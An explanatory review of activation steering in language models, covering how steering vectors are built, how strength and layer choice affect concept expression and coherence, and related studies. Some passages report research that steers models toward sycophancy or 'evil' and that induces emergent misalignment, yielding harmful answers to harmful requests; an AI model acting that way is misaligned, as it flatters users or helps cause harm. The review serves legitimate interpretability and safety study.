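# The brittleness of representation engineering in language models

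## How activation steering works and which settings it needs

Representation engineering is a group of techniques for reading or changing a neural network's behaviour through directions in its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Its most common form in large language models is activation steering. While the model runs, a user adds a vector that stands for a concept, such as joy or refusal, to its activations, which shifts the output towards that concept. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no training run, and a few hundred example texts are often enough. But it is hard to set up well. A vector that works at one strength may ruin the text at a higher one, and a setting that works for one prompt may have no effect on the next. Researchers describe such results as brittle.

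Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because activation steering requires access to the model's activations. Many of the studies are recent preprints on fairly small models, so their numbers may not hold for larger ones.

### From tokens to the next word

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta that several steering studies use, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. With h for the stream, one layer computes:

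h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the input.

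The normalisation step matters a good deal for steering. Many current models use RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

Here d is the number of entries in h, g is a learned list of gains (one per entry), ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling h barely changes the result, so a block responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its norm (its length). The stream itself keeps its norm because the division applies only to the copy that the block reads.

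Suppose the stream has two entries, h = (3, 4), and the gains are 1. The block then receives about (0.85, 1.13). If steering adds 10 to the first entry, the stream becomes (13, 4) and the block receives about (1.35, 0.42). Steering didn't change the second entry, but the block now receives less than half as much of it.

### Building a vector and adding it

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

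v = μ₊ − μ₋

Anything the two sets of texts share, such as ordinary grammar, cancels out. Their differences remain, including accidental ones, so the choice of texts needs care.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built a "joy" vector in this way. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, write 500 texts that express joy. For the other side they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model to be steered produced from an empty prompt. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each text, then over the texts, and took the difference. To steer, they changed the stream at a middle layer, at every position of a new prompt:

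h ← h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

The added vector affects the output in two ways. Each layer only adds to the stream, so αv is still there at the end, where the output matrix converts it directly into higher logits for some tokens. The later layers also take the altered stream as input, so they compute different things. At a very large strength, α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens in the steered models included "happiness", "joyful", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

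Steering also works on behaviours that can't be identified by a single word. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They presented Llama 2 7B with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the vector at a strength of 2, but when they subtracted the vector, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

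The edit is the same for every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed vector does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone may not determine how the model behaves after steering.

### Where the method came from

Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which was slow and had to be repeated for each vector. Four papers from 2023 made the approach simple enough to spread. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) along a direction associated with true statements. This raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

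Activation addition followed two months later. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a model. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the residual stream. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider field and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps this division. Zou, Phan and colleagues tried projection as well as plain addition. Projection removes the activation's component along v. Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in December, and the paper appeared at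 a conference in 2024. Their method averages over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which reduces the noise in the vector, and most later reliability studies examine this version.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in its activation space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a formal condition from earlier work by Park and colleagues. If ℓ is the model's representation of a context and ℓ_m is the direction for a concept m, then adding the direction makes the concept more probable:

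Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αℓ_m) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

The inequality gives only the sign of the change. Predicting how large the change will be and whether the text will still make sense requires a stronger form of the hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, describes these stronger forms. If a direction means the same thing in every context, one vector can serve all prompts. If distance along the direction tracks the strength of the concept, a user can adjust that strength predictably by changing α. If the directions for different concepts are at right angles, a user can change one concept without affecting the others.

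Braun considers the strong version, that nearly all concepts meet these conditions, almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that some concepts come close over a useful range. Some of the evidence against it comes from experiments on recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer), in which different distances along one direction stood for different classes rather than for more or less of the same thing. In those networks, a larger α would change the meaning as well as the amount.

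Recent theory has also divided the hypothesis into separate claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as equivalent, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Steering also requires the later layers to respond to the added vector as they would to the concept itself. Zou and colleagues warned early on that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it, so a direction that detects joy with high accuracy may not be usable for steering a model toward joy.

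### The settings

Anyone who steers a model has to settle at least six things:

- the vector, including the texts behind it;
- the strength α;
- the layer or layers to edit;
- the token positions to edit;
- the scaling, meaning whether to give v a standard length, and whether to restore the edited activation to its original norm afterwards (norm preservation);
- the number of concepts to steer at once.

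There is no standard set of answers, as a comparison of four studies makes plain.

| Study | What it edits | Strength | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Outputs of selected attention heads | α times the standard deviation of activations along the direction | Each next-token prediction |
| Turner and colleagues | Residual stream, one layer | Usually below 15 | A chosen subset |
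| Panickssery and colleagues | Residual stream, one layer | −1 and 1 in multiple-choice tests | All positions after the user's prompt |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Residual stream, one layer | 200 for the lists of likeliest tokens; 2,000 in a similar test with a normalised vector | All positions of the prompt |

The strengths in the table are not comparable with one another because the coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the recipe. A strength of 2 in one study may therefore change the activation more than a strength of 20 in another. The length of αv relative to the length of h is more informative, though papers do not always report it.

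### Measuring the result

Concept expression is how strongly the output shows the intended concept. A second language model usually scores it. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and had Gemma 3 12B mark each completion 1 or 0.

Coherence is how far the output remains fluent, sensible text. A judge model can score this too, or researchers approximate it from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. For a text of N tokens:

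cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

A model that assigns equal probability to 20 options at every step has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed the steered model's perplexity on a million tokens of ordinary web text, which measures how much steering damages the model's general ability to predict language. In their sentiment tests, Turner and colleagues used a separate model to compute the perplexity of the steered output, which measures how natural that output is.

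Steerability applies to questions with two fixed answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. The model's preference is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other, and steerability is the slope of that preference against α. If the preference rises from −2 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 3. Braun averages the preference over a whole test set at each of seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5, then fits a line to the averages. Braun separately counts anti-steerable inputs, on which steering lowers the preference for the matching answer.

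None of these measures is reliable on its own. Suppose a model steered towards joy answers every question with "happy happy happy happy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so this answer would get full marks for joy. They acknowledged this and did not claim that the score measured quality. Counting keywords, as Turner and colleagues did with wedding-related words, has the same weakness. Perplexity may not catch the problem either, since a repeated word is easy to predict. Coherence scores have the opposite weakness, because a model that ignores the steering altogether can get top marks.

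A model can avoid every falsehood on TruthfulQA by replying "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues use a main score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Reporting two numbers side by side also helps, because one can improve while the other gets worse. When Turner and colleagues steered a model called OPT away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the perplexity of its output rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

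Judges also make mistakes. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", measured concept expression jumped early, dipped, and then climbed again. The early jump came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly marked as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed much of the jump. An odd bend in a steering curve may therefore come from the measurement rather than the steering.

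### What counts as brittle

Steering is brittle when a small change in a setting or an input produces a large change in the outcome. The measure of the outcome should combine at least concept expression and coherence, such as the share of answers that are both joyful and sensible. A reasonable measure of a change in strength is the change in the length of αv as a fraction of the length of h. A small change in input could be a rewording of the same question or another question from the same dataset.

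A steering method can be weak without being brittle. Suppose a vector raises the share of joyful, sensible answers from 10% to 13% at every strength, layer and prompt tried. Its effect is small but stable, and the likely remedy is a better vector. Now suppose another vector reaches 80% at one strength but only 15% at a slightly higher one, because the text has become incoherent. This vector represents the concept well enough, but the right setting is hard to find and maintain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues are referring to this second case when they write that ad hoc tuning of α "can lead to brittle outcomes".

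If steering moves half of the prompts strongly towards the target behaviour and the other half strongly away from it, the mean effect is close to zero, just as it would be for a vector that had no effect on any prompt. Distinguishing these cases requires results for individual inputs, which many steering papers don't report.

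## How steering strength changes the output

Steering may have no visible effect at low strength and can reduce the text to a few repeated words at high strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how a simplified language model behaves between these extremes, then compared the results with eleven real models. Their theory explains why a useful range of strengths exists and why it shifts from one prompt to the next. It doesn't predict the range's width, which researchers have had to measure.

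### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model holds one vector h for each context in its training data and multiplies h by an output matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, stack of layers or normalisation. The justification is that a large network can place its context vectors almost anywhere training requires. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes the logits from Wh to W(h + αv).

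The training data are also simplified so that every token belongs to exactly one concept. All the tokens in a context come from a single concept, though the next token may come from another. A token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. The last assumption is that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words. The assumption of perfect learning is easier to defend, at least for data this simple, because when they trained such a model, its loss was about 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

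The steering vector is a difference of means, built from equal numbers of contexts with and without the target concept. Its effect on a token z depends on a single number, which the paper calls the token's log-odds:

M(z) = mean of log p(z | context) over contexts with the concept − the same mean over contexts without it

Tokens of the target concept have a positive M. All others have an M of zero or below. If p(z) is a token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is:

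p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the denominator makes the results sum to 1.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model steered towards joy has three possible next tokens. "Ecstatic" starts at a probability of 0.05 with M = 2, "happy" at 0.25 with M = 1, and "table" at 0.70 with M = −1. At α = 1, steering multiplies these probabilities by about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which gives 0.369, 0.680 and 0.258. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.307, gives the second row of the table.

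| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

"Happy" doubles and then declines, even though it is a joyful word. It loses ground to "ecstatic", whose multiplier grows faster. The slope of the curve shows when this happens:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

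The average is weighted by the steered probabilities. As α increases, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above this average. But a higher α also shifts probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average from −0.35 at α = 0 to 0.89 at α = 1 and 1.54 at α = 2. The average passes 1, the M of "happy", at α ≈ 1.11, and the probability of "happy" falls from there.

The same argument applies to a vocabulary of any size. As α increases, the probabilities of the tokens with the highest M keep rising and those of the tokens with the lowest M keep falling. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, and this peak comes at a lower α for tokens outside the target concept than for tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot", a range of α in which the model favours words for the concept but does not yet put almost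 all its probability on a few of them.

Even in this simple model, the strength at which "happy" peaks depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too high for another. If another prompt gives the same three tokens starting probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, "happy" peaks at α ≈ 0.37. The M values stay the same, because they come from the texts used to compute the vector. At α = 1.11, where "happy" peaked on the first prompt, "ecstatic" is now the most likely token, with a probability of 0.53.

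### The concept as a whole

"Ecstatic" and "happy" together go from 0.30 to 0.80, 0.98 and 0.999 as α goes from 0 to 3. Their total keeps rising although one of them is falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept always behaves like this and that its probability follows an S-shaped curve. With F for the total probability of the concept's tokens:

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

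Here r is the value before steering, and ν(α) adds up, from 0 to α, the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. For the target concept that gap is always positive, so F can only rise as α increases. F flattens at both ends because it is a probability and cannot go below 0 or above 1.

Steering strengths near the top of the curve are a poor choice. Between α = 2 and α = 3, the concept gains about two percentage points, while the probability of the word "ecstatic" rises from 0.58 to 0.80. A score for concept expression would hardly change, but the text would become much more repetitive.

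Steering toward one concept can make other concepts less likely. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability falls to zero as the steering strength α becomes very large in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give zero. A concept whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary becomes steadily less likely as α rises. Earlier theory by Park and colleagues predicted that the probability of other concepts would not change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions and definitions. In practice, they expect a concept's probability to stay the same if the concept is nearly at right angles to the steering vector v, and to change if it is entangled with the target concept.

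### The cost to general prediction

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the rise in cross-entropy is approximately:

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ V α²

V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. In the three-token example V is about 1.03, so a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.005 and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.02. Doubling a weak strength quadruples the damage. Because there is no term linear in α, very weak steering does almost no damage, and a negative strength is as harmful as a positive one of the same size.

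Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows from their assumption of perfect training, since a model already at its minimum loss can only get worse. A real model is not exactly at the minimum, so a small amount of steering might help it on some texts. The result also concerns average prediction over the training data, so it doesn't conflict with the gains in truthfulness that Li and colleagues found on questions chosen to provoke errors.

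### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, a very large α moves all the probability to the tokens with the highest M. In a real transformer, a very large α instead makes the normalised streams from different prompts almost identical. Suppose two prompts produce the streams (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and the steering vector is (1, 0). With gains of 1 and no steering, normalisation turns the streams into about (0.85, 1.13) and (−0.53, 1.31). At α = 100, they become about (1.41, 0.05) and (1.41, 0.07).

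Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in a full transformer when the edit covers every token position. The blocks after the edit read only normalised copies of the stream, so what they add to it stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv eventually outweighs everything else:

logits → Norm(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞

The prompt doesn't appear in this expression, so every prompt leads to the same distribution over the next token, though that distribution may still spread over several words. Cross-entropy levels off because the output no longer changes. The proof does not establish how large α must be for the output to get close to this limit. That depends on the length of αv relative to the ordinary activation.

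### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included character traits, such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics, such as mathematics and medicine.

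To test whether the probabilities of single tokens rise and then fall as steering strength increases, the researchers tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. The pattern also appeared when the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, and when they built the steering vector from ten texts on each side instead of 500. Because they chose tokens that were likely at high strength, the plots do not show how common the pattern is across the whole vocabulary.

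The simple formula correctly predicts the shape of the curves, but it does not reliably predict which tokens will dominate. When steering was applied at the final layer, the dominant tokens were generally the ones with the most extreme log-odds, but this was generally not the case at intermediate layers.

The experiments gave weaker support for the predicted S-curve, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call "partially verified (more often true than false)". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and steering at early layers gave erratic results. At some strengths the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the model produced degenerate text with few words related to the concept, and the concept score dropped before rising again. Some of the other dips came from errors by the judge model, like the false "evil" labels described earlier. Three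 instruction-tuned judge models from different families gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

Sampling also distorts the results. The theory describes probabilities, but the tests counted how often a concept appeared in 384 completions at each strength. A word can become many times more likely and still be too rare to appear, so the measured curve may stay flat at strengths where the underlying probability is already rising.

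The results best supported the prediction about cross-entropy. In every model, cross-entropy rose as the steering strength α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as Taimeskhanov and colleagues strengthened the "evil" vector.

### How quickly coherence fails

The theory does not directly predict whether a whole answer makes sense, so researchers run a sweep, repeating the same test at several strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest sweeps. Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, may start behaving badly in unrelated areas.

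Cao and colleagues tested whether steering could have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 prompts. They used the average difference in activations at each layer as that layer's steering vector. To test the effect of steering strength, they added these vectors to the first 16 of the original model's 64 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers scoring above 50 counted as coherent.

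| α | Coherent answers (of 313) | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

At a strength of 2.5, at least 117 answers were still coherent, because that many passed a stricter test that required coherence. Raising α by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3, therefore reduced the number of coherent answers by at least 46%.

Answers that were both harmful and coherent were most common at an intermediate strength and disappeared at α = 5. They disappeared because the output had broken down, not because strong steering had made the model safe again. At α = 3, one answer began with the same markup tag four times in a row. Refusals can't be the main explanation, because a clear refusal would have counted as coherent and the coherence scores were low.

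These strengths cannot be compared with the 200 that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used, partly because Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of sixteen layers, so the changes built up in the residual stream. They tested five strengths on one model and do not claim to have found a generally optimal strength.

### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering at the Source* that positive and negative strengths do clearly different amounts of damage in practice, although the simplified theory predicts equal damage near zero. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate ones. They generated 200 answers at each setting and repeated the run five times. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence.

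Izawa and colleagues found that strong enough steering reduced coherence whether they amplified a trait or suppressed it. Coherence fell at lower strengths and more steeply with amplification, for all six personas in both models. They suggest that amplification pushes the model towards text unlike what it normally writes, whereas suppression moves it back towards neutral answers. A strength that is safe for removing a trait may therefore be too high for adding it.

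Standard benchmarks largely did not detect the collapse. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their original level for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. In the Qwen model, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, but coherence did not worsen equally. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only modestly, and coherence failed at lower strengths than instruction following did. One likely reason MMLU scores changed so little is that a multiple-choice answer can be very short, so errors have less room to accumulate than in a long answer.

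The useful range also depends on where the vector is added. Izawa and colleagues identified three attention heads in a single layer that contribute heavily to all six personas. They compared steering those heads with steering the residual stream, using the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when they steered the stream at the end of the layer and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Across six personas and two directions, steering the heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama came from amplifying the safety-related personas.

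This is good evidence that the collapse depends on where the edit happens as well as how large it is. But the strength still needs tuning at the new location. The single-site tests used a coefficient of 2.5 for the output of a whole attention block and 7.5 for a single head.

### A narrow range in a single example

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which steering made a model refer constantly to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B. He took his steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. He chose a feature in layer 15 that responded to mentions of the tower.

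The best strength was around half the typical size of an activation at that layer, and the acceptable range around it was narrow. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, as intended. At 11, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Neither value worked for both prompts, much as we would expect from the three-token example.

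Strengths reported for other models were of little help to Louapre. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the highest activation observed for its feature. For Louapre's feature that would have meant roughly 25 to 50, but in his trials almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish. He could not explain the difference. Model size may be part of it, since Anthropic's model was much larger. The figure of half the activation size comes from one concept and one small model, so it is best treated as a starting point for a search.

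### Searching for a strength

Researchers usually choose α by grid search, trying a range of values, scoring the output at each, and keeping the best. The score has to penalise both weak steering and broken text. Louapre used three judge scores from 0 to 2, for mention of the concept, quality as a response to the instruction, and fluency. He combined them with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, useful answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores zero, as does gibberish that mentions it.

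Grid search is simple and works with any steering method, but it requires many model calls. Louapre set aside 400 prompts for tuning and 400 more for the final evaluation. With three judge calls per answer, each full pass over the tuning prompts takes 1,200 calls, and a new vector or layer requires a new search. He therefore added measures that take less computation, including the share of repeated three-word sequences. In short answers, a share above 0.2 tended to signal a problem. Grid search still produces one compromise value for all prompts.

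Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a more structured search. It first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens dominate or different prompts give the same text. It then considers only strengths below that point that raise cross-entropy by no more than a fixed amount, and chooses the one with the highest concept expression. The quadratic law could speed this up. If a strength of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.005, a limit of 0.02 on the increase allows a strength of about 0.2. The law holds only near zero, though, so a user would have to check any larger value directly.

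This narrows the range of strengths to search, but the user still has to decide what counts as degeneration and how large the budget for it should be. The choice of measure also matters. Perplexity and MMLU failed to track the loss of coherence in tests by Izawa and colleagues, so a budget based on either could allow a strength at which long answers no longer make sense. A budget based on a judge's coherence scores is safer but brings back much of the work.

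### Strengths that adapt to the input

If the best strength differs between prompts, a natural remedy is to let α depend on the activation:

h ← h + α(h)v

Several methods, including Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), ACT, and Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DAS), use coefficients that can change with the activation. MERA, from Hedström and colleagues, adapts the intervention to reduce a model's errors and includes the option of not steering at all.

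Clamping sets a feature to a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount of it. If the target level is 5, a token that has 4 units of the feature receives 1 more, and a token that has 1 unit receives 4. Anthropic used clamping for Golden Gate Claude, and Louapre later found that it increased mentions of the Eiffel Tower without harming fluency. In the AxBench study's tests on Gemma models, however, clamping did worse than adding a fixed amount, so its advantage may depend on the model. Louapre still got better results by telling the model in its prompt to mention the tower than by using his improved steering method.

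Adaptive methods can leave activations unchanged when they need no steering, which a constant α cannot do. They still need tuning. Clamping requires choosing a target level instead of α, and any rule for α(h) requires choosing how strongly it should respond to h.

### Steering only the first tokens

Strength can also vary over time. Many methods edit the activation for every token the model generates, so a small distortion recurs at each step. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested a shorter intervention called Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and continues for a few tokens at most. It uses existing vectors and steering operations.

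A brief edit can have a lasting effect because later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. Each token supplies a key, which determines how much weight it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Steering the last prompt token changes both. It also changes the first generated words, which become context for everything that follows.

Zhu and Zhu support this with a theorem about a single attention head. Under certain conditions, some change to the last prompt token gives the head exactly the same output as adding another token to the prompt. The proof constructs that change for one state of the token reading the context. For other states the match may be inexact, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the distance from the set of states where the match is exact. The theorem covers one head with the rest of the context fixed, and an ordinary difference-of-means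 vector is not necessarily the change it describes. The theorem makes Prefix Steering plausible, but the evidence for using it comes from the experiments.

Those experiments covered four models and five tasks. Short interventions, sometimes on one token, often kept much of the behavioural control of full steering and did less harm to general abilities. This trade-off between control and general abilities was competitive with prompting and adaptive-strength methods, and better in some settings. The effect could also last a long time. On tasks where the model had to reason before answering in a set format, early steering still influenced the format of the answer.

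Cao and colleagues used a similar schedule in their main experiments, steering the whole prompt and only the first three generated tokens. The steering still influenced the model's behaviour in answers of up to 600 tokens. This is a less strict test, because every later token could still attend to the edited prompt.

Prefix Steering also lets the user choose how many tokens to steer. Zhu and Zhu show that stronger steering at one position can, under some conditions, approximate weaker steering over several positions. A user who steers fewer tokens may therefore have to raise α to get the same effect, and has to search again for the value at which the text breaks down.

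## Why the choice of layer matters

Even a well-chosen steering strength is of little use if the vector is added at the wrong layer. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness, one layer at a time. Steering at the early layers barely changed the answers. Steering at layer 15 moved them towards the trait, while steering at some other layers moved them away from it.

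Layers differ in whether the model has computed the concept yet, whether the output matrix can decode the concept in its current form, and how the remaining layers respond to an edit.

### What changes from layer to layer

Given the prompt "Big Ben is located in", the model predicts the next word from the residual stream of the last token, "in". At the start, that stream holds little more than the vector for "in". Attention blocks then add information about Big Ben, and later layers turn it into a prediction such as "London". Until then, there is no prediction for a steering vector to strengthen or replace.

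Even when a layer contains the relevant information, it may not be in a form that directly affects the output. A token gets a high logit when the normalised residual stream points along its row of the output matrix. A middle layer could represent "the city is London" along a direction that hardly overlaps with the row for "London", and later layers would then have to translate it. A steering vector along that direction could affect the output only through those later layers.

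Later layers can amplify an edit or undo it. A small edit δ at one layer changes the activation at a later layer by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the later activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. Suppose J triples the first entry and multiplies the second by 0.2. An edit of (1, 0) then becomes (3, 0), and an edit of (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.2). Layers only add to the residual stream, so the second edit shrinks because the layers in between add (0, −0.8) in response. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, build steering vectors from the directions that J amplifies most, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

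Editing an early layer leaves more layers that can respond to the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that resist steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, its results were clearer with an edit at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50, possibly because the earlier edit left more layers to correct it. In Gemma-2-27B, resistance was also more common with an edit at layer 22 than at layer 34. This evidence is weak because the researchers chose the layers partly for how well they showed the effect.

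### The Linear Accessibility Profile

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a way to find a suitable layer before steering. The method, called the Linear Accessibility Profile, uses three measurements at every layer, taken on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".

The main measurement uses the logit lens, an existing technique that treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to the stream at layer ℓ:

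logits(ℓ) = W Norm(h_ℓ)

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct token has the highest logit

This requires no training. For the next measurement, Billa trains a small neural network f to correct the stream before the output matrix reads it:

A_mlp(ℓ) = the same share, with h_ℓ + f(h_ℓ) in place of h_ℓ

probe gap(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

A large gap means the layer contains the answer in a form the output matrix cannot yet use. The last measurement, perturbation sensitivity (λ), is the change in the final logits per unit of random change at layer ℓ. Billa adds ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the stream, and averages the results. Where λ is high, later layers greatly amplify even random changes, so the effect of a steering vector is hard to predict.

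The table gives all three for simple sums on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layer | A_lin | A_mlp | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 1,038 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 880 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 807 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 699 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 583 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 415 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 1,469 |

At layer 18, the trained network could recover 88% of the answers, while the output matrix could recover none. By layer 23, the output matrix could recover more than two thirds of them. Steering also worked better where the output matrix could recover more answers. A difference-of-means vector for one answer raised that answer's probability by 0.239 at layer 23 but by only 0.006 at layer 13, the middle of the model.

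Billa divides layers into three regimes:

- If A_mlp is low, the model does not yet represent the concept there, and no steering method can work.
- If A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, the concept is present but the output matrix cannot read it. Difference-of-means steering fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If A_lin is high, difference-of-means steering works.

The main tests on Gemma-2-2B covered five families of tasks: sums, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations such as opposites, and analogies. In all five, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13 had almost no effect in any family. Steering at the late layer with the highest A_lin raised the target's probability by 0.157 to 0.386 in every family except geography. For geography, A_lin was highest at the final layer, but steering failed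 there and worked at layer 22. Billa therefore recommends leaving out the final layer, where the logit lens can be misleading.

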